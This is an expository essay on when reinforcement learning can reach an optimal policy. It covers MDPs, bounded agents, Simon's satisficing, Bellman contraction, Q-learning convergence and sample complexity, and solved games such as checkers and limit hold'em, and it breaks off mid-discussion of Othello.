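# When reinforcement learning can reach a perfect policy, and when a limited agent cannot

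## What it means for a policy to be optimal, and for an agent to be limited

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program is never shown the right action, but receives a number after each action and adjusts its behavior in response. In some problems, a best way of acting provably exists, and a learner can find it and stop learning. In others, the best way of acting takes too much computation to find, is too complex for the learner to represent, or does not exist. This section uses a robot vacuum cleaner to introduce the exact terms needed to tell these cases apart.

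The *agent* is the control program that chooses what the machine does. The *environment* is everything that responds to those choices, including the flat, the dirt, the owner, and the machine's own motors and battery, which the program cannot change at will. Each round starts with the battery either full or low, and the program chooses to clean or dock. It then receives points, called the *reward*. Cleaning on a full battery earns 2 points and leaves the battery low. Cleaning on a low battery has a 50% chance of earning 2 points and leaving the battery low. Otherwise, the battery runs out, the owner carries the machine back to the dock to charge, and the program receives −6 points. Docking earns no points and fills the battery.

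The battery level is the *state*. The program can see the state, which, together with the program's action, determines the probabilities of the next state and reward. A problem with this property is a *Markov decision process* (MDP).

A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, given what the agent has to go on. Its *value* is the total reward it earns on average from a given starting point, usually with *discounting*, which makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 the total is

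r₁ + 0.9 r₂ + 0.81 r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward of the first round, r₂ that of the second, and so on. Part of the reason is arithmetical: a machine that runs for ever would otherwise pile up an infinite total under almost any sensible policy, and nobody can rank infinities. (Games and trips through a maze come to an end, so there a plain sum will do.)

Cleaning when full and docking when low produces the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on from a full battery. With discounting, these add up to 2/(1 − 0.81), or about 10.5. From a low battery, a round with no reward comes first, so the total is 0.9 times as large, about 9.5. Similar sums give the values of the other three policies that always take the same action at a given battery level. The last two columns give the values for an owner who minds the trip to the sofa less and sets the penalty at 1 instead of 6.

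| Policy | Penalty 6, from full | Penalty 6, from low | Penalty 1, from full | Penalty 1, from low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean when full, dock when low | 10.5 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Always clean | −4.8 | −7.6 | 10.7 | 9.7 |
| Always dock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dock when full, clean when low | 0 | −3.6 | 0 | 0.9 |

A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher value. In a finite MDP with discounting, at least one deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every state. With the penalty at 6, the cautious policy in the first row is optimal.

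With the penalty at 1, the reckless policy does slightly better from both starting points, even though the flat and the battery are the same as before. So "perfect" always means perfect for the stated reward and discount factor. A chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may become superb at capturing them and still lose the game.

Whether a reward can express every goal is a separate dispute. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) draws on a result by Michael Bowling and colleagues, which shows that an MDP reward function can capture a person's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy five axioms. One of them, completeness, requires the person to prefer one of any two outcomes or be genuinely indifferent between them. If someone thinks happiness and justice cannot be compared, no such reward function captures their preferences, and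 the optimal policy of any MDP optimizes something else.

### Three ways to have no perfect answer

People say that a problem "has no perfect answer" in three quite different situations.

In chess, every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play their best, so a best policy exists. A big enough computer could find it from the opening position, but this would take more computation than anybody has. Players, human or machine, therefore use approximations.

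Without its battery sensor, the vacuum cleaner cannot carry out the best policy, even though that policy is easy to find because the table already contains it. The machine has to treat a full battery and a low one alike, so it cannot follow "clean when full, dock when low", however long it trains. Faster hardware would not help, because the best policy lies outside what the agent can represent or remember. A single bit of memory would help, because a machine that starts on a full battery could then alternate between cleaning and docking, with cleaning first.

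An agent's *agent state* is everything it carries from one step to the next, including its memory and learned parameters. A *bounded agent* has only finitely many possible agent states. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, Hadi reports from a journal-club session that David Abel, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses a formal model of this kind. The agent in that model has a finite set of internal states, a rule for updating them, and a policy that maps internal states to actions.

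Limits of this kind also make "optimal" harder to define. In the full set of policies, one is guaranteed to be best from every state, but a restricted set may contain no such policy. Suppose the sensorless vacuum can clean at random in a fixed share of rounds. With the penalty at 6, it does best by cleaning roughly a third of the time if it starts full, and a little over a quarter of the time if it starts low. A definition of "optimal" for a limited agent therefore needs to specify the starting state, or which starting states to average over.

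In the remaining case, no optimal policy exists, even for an agent with unlimited computation and memory. Suppose someone offers to pay you whatever number you name, as long as it is below 1. Whatever number you name, a higher one would have paid more, so you can get as close to 1 as you like but never reach it. The agent can still have an *epsilon-optimal* policy, one whose value is within some chosen small amount, epsilon, of the best value. This problem never arises in a finite MDP with discounting, because it requires infinitely many actions or states.

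Real problems can combine these difficulties. A chess program may lack both the time to find perfect play and the memory to store it. It matters which difficulty someone means, because the remedies differ. An agent that lacks time needs more computation, one that can't store or observe enough needs more memory or better sensors, and the number game has no remedy.

### Simon's case for "good enough"

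The classic argument about limited agents comes from economics and concerns people. Economists had built their theory on "economic man", who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, has complete information about his options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to solve whatever optimisation problem results. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), wanted to replace him with an agent with only as much knowledge and computing power as real organisms could have. Two years later, Simon named the project *bounded rationality*.

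Simon wrote that the classical rules of choice require the chooser to attach a definite payoff to every possible outcome, rank all the payoffs consistently, and know either which outcome each option leads to or the probability of each outcome. He found "a complete lack of evidence" that people do, or could do, these computations in any complex choice. He also wrote that part of what a theorist calls the environment may lie inside the organism's skin. He treated a limit on how much a person can compute like a limit on how fast she can run, as a restriction on her options rather than a lapse from rationality.

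He replaced maximising with a simple rule. The chooser sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, looks at options one after another, and takes the first satisfactory one. The dividing line is an *aspiration level*, which rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are not. This adjustment matters because no option might meet a fixed standard, whereas a standard that falls with every failure tends to reach a level that some option meets.

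Simon's main example was chess. Sixteen moves, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. A player who looks only for a line that leads to a clearly won position, and checks the opponent's replies to that line, needs to examine far fewer. Simon tried this himself on only two middle-game positions and examined fewer than 100 variations in each. He called his method "casual empiricism" and did not claim to know how often people choose this way.

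Simon's companion article of 1956 introduced the word *satisfice* for taking the first option that is good enough, and argued from psychology. He wrote that in the few comparisons made, theories of learning fitted observed behaviour rather better than theories of rational choice. He concluded that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not, in general, optimise.

This is different from the claim that organisms do the best they can within their limits, as Simon's example of selling a house shows. Offers arrive over time, and the seller must accept or refuse each day's offers before seeing the next day's. Suppose there is one offer a day for three days, every price between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely, and the seller has to take whatever comes on the last day. The last day's offer averages $15,000, so on the second day she should refuse anything lower. Half the time she will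 sell on the second day, for $17,500 on average, and half the time she will wait and get $15,000 on average, so her expected price over the last two days is $16,250. On the first day, she should therefore refuse anything below $16,250. Simon proved in an appendix that, in general, the right acceptance price on any day is what the seller can expect to get if she turns down that day's offers and sets her later prices optimally.

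This seller works under a constraint, since she cannot see tomorrow's offers, and she still maximises. No other rule open to her earns more on average. But look at what she needed to know: the probability of every offer on every remaining day. A seller without that information starts high, watches what comes in, and shifts her price until she gets an offer she will take. This second seller satisfices. She may end up with the same money. Nothing guarantees that she does as well as someone with her information and her head for figures could have done, and Simon said as much: the approximations that organisms use may not be the best even among those simple enough for them to handle. (Bounded optimality, which means running the program that earns the most among all the programs a machine can run, belongs with the first seller.)

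Satisficing can be treated as maximising with the cost of search included, so that the agent stops looking once another look costs more than it brings in. This works when somebody outside the problem knows the costs and can do the calculation, but an agent inside the problem has to do more thinking to decide when to stop. Simon agreed that with known costs one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence. He replied that the organism generally does not know the costs, and that this ignorance was the reason for wanting a less ambitious theory. The statistician Leonard Savage met a related problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he noticed that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to obey the theory of rational choice in full, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the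 cost of thinking, and suspected that the attempt would end in paradox, though he could not prove it.

### Learning that stops and learning that goes on

Abel and colleagues identify three "dogmas", assumptions that researchers rarely state. The second is that an agent learns its policy through a search that ends. For example, an agent plays an enormous number of games of backgammon or Go, arrives at optimal play, and no longer needs to learn. Researchers therefore prize algorithms that *converge*, or settle on one fixed solution. Abel and colleagues ask the field to study learning as adaptation instead, where agents keep improving and have no final answer to reach. An agent that keeps adjusting to whatever part of the world it currently faces is *tracking*.

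For support, Abel and colleagues quote Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook: "Trying to maximize a quantity does not mean that that quantity is ever maximized." Sutton and Barto explained that the agent is always trying to increase its reward. Abel and colleagues cite the remark to the 2018 edition, apparently by mistake. Hadi reports that Henley Smith, who took part in the session with Abel, traced it to a 2015 draft and pointed out that the published book omits it.

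The remark only distinguishes trying to increase reward from succeeding, which is not enough to support the case for endless adaptation. It is consistent with an agent that tries to increase its reward, reaches the maximum and stays there. The vacuum cleaner with a working sensor is such an agent. As long as the flat and the owner stay the same, "finding a solution" correctly describes what it has to do. Abel and colleagues allow for this by counting agents that solve a specific problem as an important special case. They also concede that "dogma" sounds harsher than they intend.

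An agent that lacks a perfect answer also doesn't have to keep learning for that reason alone. A chess program can stop when its training budget runs out. The sensorless vacuum can settle permanently on a cleaning frequency, and a player of the number game can name 0.999 and stop. An agent needs some further reason to keep learning forever, such as a world that changes, or one so much larger than the agent that the agent cannot hold an optimal solution (the big world hypothesis).

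The adaptation picture also lacks a definition of "adaptation", its central term. In the session, Abel offered four candidates: the presence of a special learning mechanism, a meaningful change in behaviour due to experience, a reduction in uncertainty, or better performance on a task. An agent can meet one of these without meeting the others. For example, it may greatly reduce its uncertainty without changing its behaviour. Hadi found the criticism of the old picture compelling but the replacement thin, and asked what the agent is supposed to adapt to and over what timescales. Abel and colleagues list evaluation among the open problems. One standard measure is regret, the reward an agent forgoes by not following the best policy, so another measure is needed where there is no best policy.

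## A small maze: an optimum that exists and can be learned

An agent walks along a corridor of three cells, and in each cell it can step right or left. Stepping right from cell 3 reaches the goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the trip. Stepping left from cell 1 reaches an exit, which gives a reward of 0.5 and also ends the trip. Every other step gives a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9. The corridor is a Markov decision process with three states and two actions, small enough to solve by hand. An agent that doesn't know the layout at first can learn the solution by walking around.

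Somebody who knows the layout can find the best policy by *value iteration*. Write a 0 in every cell, then go through the cells in sweeps. For each action in a cell, take the reward it earns and add 0.9 times the number that the last sweep left in the cell it leads to. Keep the higher of the two results. (A door that ends the trip leads to no further cell, so only its reward counts.)

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
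|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After sweep 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| After sweep 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After sweep 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The first sweep records only the rewards at the two doors. The second carries the goal's value back to cell 2, and the third carries it back to cell 1, where walking toward the goal is now worth 0.81, more than taking the exit. A fourth sweep leaves all the values unchanged.

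If the discount factor is lowered to 0.7, walking to the goal from cell 1 is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the agent should take the exit, which is worth 0.5. From cell 2 it should still head for the goal, which is worth 0.7 from there, against 0.35 for turning back to the exit. The best action in cell 1 changes at a discount factor of about 0.707, the square root of one half. Lowering the discount factor changes the objective, and that changes the best policy, as it did with the vacuum cleaner's penalty.

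### Why there is exactly one answer

The numbers in the last row satisfy the *Bellman optimality equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V\*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, γ is the discount factor, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum is the average value of the next state, weighted by probability. The value of a state is therefore the immediate reward for its best action plus the discounted average value of the next state.

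Although V\* appears on both sides, the equation has exactly one solution in any finite MDP with a discount factor below 1. The proof uses a property called *contraction*, which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) derive in a few lines in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*.

If the largest gap between any two lists of state values is d, applying one sweep to both lists reduces it to γd or less. For a given state and action, the reward is the same in both calculations, so it cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference is γ times the average gap over the next states, which is at most γd because an average can't exceed the largest gap. The sweep then keeps the best action's result in each state. Since each action's two results differ by at most γd, the two maxima also differ by at most γd, even if they come from different actions.

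Suppose two different lists both solved the equation, and let d be the gap between them. A sweep would leave both lists unchanged, so the gap would still be d. But a sweep reduces the gap to at most γd, so d must be zero. The equation therefore has at most one solution.

There is also at least one solution. If the first sweep changes no entry by more than c, the second changes none by more than γc, the third by γ²c, and so on, so the changes to any entry add up to at most c/(1 − γ). The entries therefore converge to a limit that another sweep doesn't change, so the limit is a solution. The same argument, applied to the difference between any starting list and the solution, shows that after k sweeps the error is at most γᵏ times the initial error.

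Without discounting, the equation no longer has a unique solution. If γ is 1 and every cell in the corridor starts with a value of 5, stepping into another cell looks better than taking either door, so every sweep leaves the values at 5 and they satisfy the equation. An agent that acted on these values could move between the cells forever and earn nothing. With γ at 0.9, the first sweep reduces each value to 4.5 and the second to 4.05, and the false values keep shrinking until the doors affect the values again.

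### One policy for every starting point

An optimal policy can be obtained from V\* by choosing, in each state, an action that achieves the maximum in the Bellman equation. Such an action always exists when there are finitely many actions. The resulting policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Its value function satisfies the Bellman equation with the maximum replaced by the chosen actions. V\* satisfies the same equation, which has only one solution by the contraction argument, so the policy's value is exactly V\*.

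No other policy earns more reward, even one that acts randomly or remembers the whole trip. Suppose the agent follows any such policy for k steps and then receives the discounted V\* of the state it has reached. The last step can't have raised the total, because V\* of the previous state already assumes the best action there. The same is true of each earlier step, so the total is at most V\* of the starting state. As k grows, discounting shrinks the final V\* term toward zero, which leaves the policy's own value. The argument works from any starting state, so the same policy is best from all of them.

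The corridor reaches its exact values in three sweeps because every good trip through it is short. The vacuum cleaner's task never ends, and its values get closer to the exact ones without reaching them. If the values start at zero, the largest error starts at about 10.5 and shrinks by 10% with each sweep, so it takes 67 sweeps to fall below 0.01. Chen and colleagues give the general bound as log(starting error/ε)/(1 − γ) sweeps for an error of ε. This doesn't depend on the number of states, though each sweep still has to visit every state.

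An alternative method, *policy iteration*, reaches the optimum exactly and stops. It computes the values of the current policy, switches each state to the action that looks best under those values, and repeats. Suppose the corridor agent starts with "always step left", which is worth 0.5, 0.45 and 0.405 from cells 1, 2 and 3. The first revision changes the action in cell 3 to stepping right, the second does the same in cell 2 and the third in cell 1, after which no switch improves the policy. The process has to end because each revision gives a better policy, and three cells with two actions allow only eight deterministic policies.

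### Learning the corridor by walking it

An agent that doesn't know the layout can't run these sweeps, because it can't calculate where a step will take it. Christopher Watkins proposed Q-learning for this situation in his 1989 thesis. Watkins and Dayan proved in *Q-Learning* (1992) that the method converges to the optimum.

The agent keeps a table with one number for each action in each state, which makes six numbers for the corridor. The number Q(s, a) estimates what the agent earns if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. After each step, the agent changes one entry:

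new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max over b of Q(s′, b) ]

The bracket holds the reward the agent just received plus the discounted value of the best action in its new state, as currently estimated in the table. The *step size* α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the value in the bracket. The agent can make this update without a map of the maze or any transition probabilities.

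Start with a table of zeros, set α to one half, and let the agent walk from cell 1 to the goal six times.

| Trip | Right in cell 1 | Right in cell 2 | Right in cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The goal's value gradually spreads backwards, as it did in value iteration. On the sixth trip, the entry for walking from cell 1 rises above 0.5, the true value of the exit. With more trips, the three entries approach 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

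The update uses the table's value for the best next action, even if the agent takes a different one. An agent that chooses every action at random therefore learns the same optimal values as one that mostly heads for the goal. Singh et al. call such methods *off-policy* and point out that they can separate exploring from acting well. Proving convergence for methods that learn only about the policy in use requires specifying much more about how the agent explores.

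### What Watkins and Dayan proved

The theorem covers finite MDPs with bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. If the exploration, step sizes and table meet certain conditions, every table entry converges to its optimal value with probability 1.

The proof turns the agent's history into a card game. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and step size α of one step the agent took. The newest card is on top of the deck, and the bottom card holds the starting table. To play action a in state s, the player goes down the deck to the first card that matches both and tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card and looks for the next match. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the starting table's entry for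 the current state and action, and the game ends.

After two trips to the goal, the deck holds two cards for "right in cell 3". The first coin gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and the second does so with probability 1/4, since it is flipped only if the first fails. In the remaining 1/4 of cases, the value is the starting 0. The average is 0.75, as in the table. Watkins and Dayan prove that, at every stage, each entry in the Q-table exactly equals the corresponding optimal value in the card game. They then prove that, as the deck grows, the card game's probabilities and rewards approach those of the real world, so its optimal values must approach the real ones too.

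Suppose the corridor agent always takes the action with the highest entry, and happens to try the exit first. That entry rises above 0 while all the others stay at 0, so the agent leaves by the exit on every later trip and never finds the goal. An occasional random step would fix this. In the corridor, a limited number of these steps would be enough, because the rewards and moves there are not random. Where they are random, any finite number of tries can give misleading results by chance, and Watkins and Dayan argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy without trying every action in every state infinitely many times.

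The step sizes for each entry must shrink slowly enough that they add up to infinity, but fast enough that their squares add up to a finite number. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meets both requirements.

The requirement that the squared step sizes have a finite sum deals with noise. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 2 or 0 on a coin toss, so the average is still 1. With α fixed at one half, the entry for "right in cell 3" jumps up after every 2 and down after every 0, and in the long run it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. If α shrinks over time instead, the updates average out this noise.

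The step sizes need an infinite sum so that the agent can overcome the values in its starting table. If the goal always gives a reward of 1, as before, but the step sizes are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite and each starting value always keeps at least half its weight. The entry for the goal levels off at 0.5, the entry for the exit levels off at 0.25, and the entry for walking from cell 1 never gets past about 0.10. The agent therefore ends up preferring the exit, however long it practises.

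**The table needs a separate entry for each action in each state.** Suppose cells 1 and 3 look alike to the agent, so that they share a row. Experience in either cell then changes the same entries, and the values they settle at depend on how often the agent visits each cell. With a discount factor of 0.7, this also makes the policy wrong, because the agent should step left in cell 1 and right in cell 3, and a shared row can't represent both choices. Watkins and Dayan note that Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a full look-up table. The theorem also treats the entries as exact real numbers, which no finite machine can store. Whether Q-learning with finitely many internal states can converge in the same sense is a separate question.

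Watkins and Dayan extend the result to undiscounted problems in which the agent must eventually reach a goal state whatever it does. The corridor doesn't meet this condition, because the agent could move back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever.

### How much experience is enough

In the corridor, the best action in each cell is worth at least 0.17 more than the other. Once every entry is less than 0.085 away from its true value, the highest entry in each cell therefore marks the best action, and further learning can't improve the policy. The convergence theorem implies that the agent will eventually reach this point. But an agent that doesn't know the true values can't tell when it has reached it, so it needs a bound on how much experience is enough to know when it can stop.

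The cleanest bounds assume a simulator in which the learner can try any action in any state at will. A simple plan is to try every action in every state the same number of times, record how often each next state follows, and solve the resulting MDP as if those frequencies were the true probabilities. For S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Chen and colleagues prove that this plan finds an epsilon-optimal policy, with high probability, after a total number of tries on the order of

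S A / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

leaving aside constants and logarithms. They also prove that in the worst case no method can do better. Halving the permitted shortfall ε quadruples the bill. Moving the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by a thousand.

For a problem the size of the corridor, with γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives 600,000 tries. The corridor needs only six, one for each action in each cell, if the learner knows that nothing in it is random. The formula is for the hardest problem of a given size. In the proof, that problem has a state that gives a reward of 1 each round and keeps the agent there with a probability near 1. Otherwise, the agent moves to a dead state that gives no reward. If the probability of staying is 0.9630, the state's value is about 7.50, and if it is 0.9674, about 7.73. To choose well between two actions with these probabilities, a learner has to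 tell them apart from random outcomes, and it needs about 1,850 outcomes just to reduce the noise to the size of the difference.

This bound took more than a decade to settle. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2012) presented the first bound of this worst-case kind for estimating optimal action values, and concluded that it had completely closed the gap between what is achievable and what is necessary. According to Chen and colleagues, however, the early optimality proofs held only for very large samples, on the order of S²A/(1 − γ)² or more. Work published from 2020 onwards extended the result to every useful level of accuracy.

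Some problems need fewer samples than the worst case. If the starting state has little effect after about t rounds, whatever the agent does, then t replaces one factor of 1/(1 − γ) in the number of samples needed. *Optimal Sample Complexity of Stable Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves this with matching upper and lower bounds. With γ at 0.99 and t at 5, that factor falls from 100 to 5.

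Plain Q-learning needs more tries. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, proved that it needs on the order of S A / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²), and built a problem with four states and two actions on which fewer aren't enough. The cause is the maximum in the update. If two actions are both worth 1 and each estimate is off by 0.1 in either direction with equal chance, the larger estimate averages 1.05, and the agent passes this excess back from state to state. A modified version of Q-learning removes the extra factor when ε is below 1. According to Chen and colleagues, nobody yet knows whether any method that uses as little memory as Q-learning can match the best bound at every accuracy.

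Li and colleagues also collect the guarantees for different step sizes. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfies Watkins and Dayan's conditions for convergence, but the bound on the number of updates it needs contains a factor of 2 to the power 1/(1 − γ), which is about 1,000 at a discount factor of 0.9 and about 10³⁰ at 0.99. Steps of 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t), where t counts the updates, satisfy the same conditions and avoid this factor. A small constant step size violates the conditions, so the entries never quite settle, but they still get within ε with the same bound on updates as these steps, so an agent that only has to be nearly right doesn't need convergence.

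### When the table no longer fits

All these bounds grow in proportion to the number of states, which can itself grow very quickly. If we add lamps to the corridor, each on or off, and include them in the state in case they affect the reward at the goal, every lamp doubles the number of states. With 10 lamps there are 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 states and 6,144 table entries, which any computer can handle. With 100 lamps there are about 3.8 × 10³⁰ states. An agent that updated a billion entries a second would need some 17,000 times the age of the universe to update each entry once, and Watkins and Dayan's theorem requires it to update every entry infinitely often.

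The first part of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) covers methods that use tables, for which exact solutions can be found. The second part replaces the table with a formula, such as a neural network, that has far fewer adjustable numbers (parameters) than there are states. What the agent learns in one state then changes its estimates in others. This makes large problems manageable, but the convergence proof no longer applies because it depends on separate table entries. With too few parameters, it may even be a mistake to settle on fixed values for them.

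The corridor with 100 lamps is still a finite MDP, so the proof that a best policy exists applies to it unchanged. If the lamps have no effect, the best policy is to step right every time, as before. An agent with a full table would have to learn this separately for each of the roughly 10³⁰ patterns of light.

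## Solved games and Hex: what perfect play costs

The corridor with 100 lamps has far too many states for a table, and so do most board games. But the rules of a board game are known, so a computer can calculate perfect play without trial and error. Programmers have done this for checkers and, very nearly, for one form of poker, and one researcher claims to have done it for Othello. Their accounts show how much computer time and storage the calculations took. In Hex, a program plays perfectly on small boards, so researchers can measure how much training a learner needs to reach the same level.

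In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of six-sided cells. Black tries to join the top edge to the bottom edge with an unbroken chain of stones, and White tries to join the left edge to the right. A toy board has four cells, with A and B in the top row and C and D below them. Every pair of cells touches except A and D.

### Working backwards from the end

Suppose Black opens at A. White replies at C, which touches both B and D. Black can fill only one of those, so White takes the other and completes a chain from left to right. Opening at A therefore loses. If Black opens at B instead, the stone touches both C and D. White can block only one, so Black takes the other and wins. The empty board is a win for Black because Black needs only one winning move.

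This method is *backward induction*. The rules give the value of every finished position, and each earlier position takes its value from the positions that can follow it:

V(p) = max over m of [ −V(p·m) ]

Here V(p) is the value of position p for the player whose turn it is, and p·m is the position after move m. The minus sign is needed because the turn passes to the opponent, whose gain is the player's loss. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the position after Black opens at A is worth 1 to White, so the opening is worth −1 to Black. Opening at B is worth 1 to Black, which is the maximum.

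Value iteration carried the goal's reward back through the corridor in much the same way. The calculation always finishes if the game can last only a limited number of moves. A player who then always picks a move with the maximum value is sure of at least the starting value, because each value already assumes the opponent's best reply. Ernst Zermelo stated in 1913 that chess therefore has a definite result if both sides play their best.

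Dice don't spoil the argument, since the calculation can average over the rolls. Hidden cards do, as poker will show.

Full backward induction visits every position, but a proof of the result can skip most of them. Once B turns out to win, nobody needs to examine the other three openings. A proof that Black wins needs only one winning move at each of Black's turns, but it must cover every possible move at White's. *Alpha-beta search* drops a line of play as soon as it can no longer affect the result. In a game with b moves per turn and d turns, it examines about b^(d/2) positions at best, instead of b^d. With 10 moves per turn and 20 turns, that is 10 billion positions instead of 10²⁰.

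### Three degrees of "solved"

Victor Allis defined three degrees of solving a game in his 1994 thesis. A game is *ultra-weakly solved* if somebody has proved who wins from the opening position, even if nobody knows how. Hex on large boards is an example. A game of Hex can't end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then use that strategy as if moving second, placing another stone anywhere whenever the strategy called for a cell the extra stone already occupied. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the first player must have a winning strategy, although the proof doesn't show what it is.

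A *weak* solution adds a strategy that gets the proven result from the opening position. On the toy board, Black can do this by opening at B and then taking C or D, whichever is free. A *strong* solution also covers every other position that legal play can reach, including how White wins if Black opens at A.

### Checkers from both ends

In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) announced a weak solution of checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. They had begun in 1989 and worked both forward from the start of the game and backward from the end.

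For the end of the game, the researchers computed the value of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten. The finished database holds 39 trillion positions in 237 gigabytes. They computed the positions with up to eight pieces between 1989 and 1996, then stopped because the rest was too hard for the computers of the day. In 2001, newer computers could do those seven years of work in a month. In one position with ten pieces, the winning side needs 279 moves, counting both players' moves, to force the win.

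A managing program worked forward from the opening, storing the growing proof and listing the positions still to be settled. Other programs searched those positions, trying to reach the database. Chinook, the team's checkers player, first searched each position for about 15 seconds. If it proved nothing, a second program searched for 100 seconds, always extending the line that seemed to need the least work to settle. To decide what to search first, the manager treated a position as won if Chinook's estimate of the advantage passed a threshold, and completed a proof on that assumption. It then raised the threshold and started again, until only proven wins counted.

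The result was a draw. Alpha-beta reasoning cut the roughly 300 three-move openings down to 19. Once the team had shown that one of Black's first moves draws, they only had to show that none of the others wins, which takes one good White reply to each. The forward search covered about 10¹⁴ positions, so even counting those in the database, the proof examined fewer than one position in a million. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that storing a value for every position would take about 10¹⁸ bytes even with excellent compression, so they thought a strong solution was unlikely soon.

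A computation this long could contain errors. The team checked its results for consistency, and independent researchers verified some of them. Schaeffer and colleagues also argued that a wrong value 40 moves deep would almost certainly not change the final result, because the error would have to propagate through every choice back to the opening.

Chinook was already much stronger than any human player by 1996, eleven years before the proof, but its results against people could not show whether it was perfect. The proof guarantees at least a draw, but it doesn't always show how to win after the opponent blunders.

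### Poker, and what "essentially solved" means

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is poker for two players with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. It has about 3 × 10¹⁷ states, fewer than checkers, but it is harder to solve because each player holds two private cards. The value of a position depends on which cards the opponent probably holds, and that depends on how the opponent would have played each hand earlier. Working backwards therefore fails, and a strong solution isn't well defined.

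Perfect play in this game is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. It usually involves choosing some actions at random, because a player who bets only on good cards reveals when they have them. *Exploitability* measures how far a strategy is from perfect. It is the value of the game minus the strategy's average payoff against the opponent who plays best against it.

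In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. One who plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each, has an exploitability of 0.1 per game, because an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the games and loses 30%. But the player with zero exploitability only breaks even against somebody who always plays rock, while a player who noticed the habit would win every time by playing paper.

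In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) found a nearly perfect strategy by self-play. Their method starts from *counterfactual regret minimization*. For each action at each decision point, the program keeps a running total, called the action's regret, of how much more that action would have earned than the strategy did. In the next round of self-play, it chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If betting has a regret of 3, calling 1 and folding −5, it bets 75% of the time, calls 25% of the time and never folds.

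With these totals, folding would have to make up 5 points before the program tried it again. The new version, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero, so the program tries an action again as soon as it starts to do well. It also updates the whole game in every round, where earlier versions usually sampled parts of it. Bowling and colleagues ran 1,579 rounds on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. The run took 68.5 days, equivalent to 900 years on a single core, and used 10.9 terabytes of disk space.

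The final strategy has an exploitability of 0.000986 big blinds (the unit of stakes) per game. To decide whether this was close enough to zero, Bowling and colleagues imagined someone playing the perfect counter-strategy for 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, or about 61 million games. Luck moves the result of one game by about 5 big blinds, which averages out to about 0.00064 per game over that lifetime. For this opponent to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead, the strategy would have to lose about 0.00105 per game. The strategy loses less than that, so they called the game *essentially weakly solved*.

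This threshold depends on how long people live. Over one lifetime, the opponent expects to win about 60,000 big blinds, and luck typically shifts the total by 39,000. Over 100 lifetimes, which a computer could simulate, the expected winnings would be about 15 times the typical effect of luck, so nobody could mistake the strategy for an exact solution. The strategy is epsilon-optimal, with a very small, known epsilon.

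Bowling and colleagues calculated the best counter-strategy through the whole game, so their figure applies to every possible opponent. They also settled an old question about the dealer's advantage, which they put at between 0.0877 and 0.0897 big blinds per game.

### Othello, and how firm the claim is

Othello has roughly 10²⁸ positions, about 20 million times as many as checkers. Takizawa (2023) claims in *Othello is Solved* to have proved that the game is a draw.

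Takizawa began by listing all the positions with 50 empty squares, ten moves into the game. There are 2,958,551 with a legal move, counting symmetric positions once. Takizawa used Edax, an existing Othello program, to estimate the result of each, then picked 2,587 positions whose predicted results, if all correct, would imply that the opening position is a draw.

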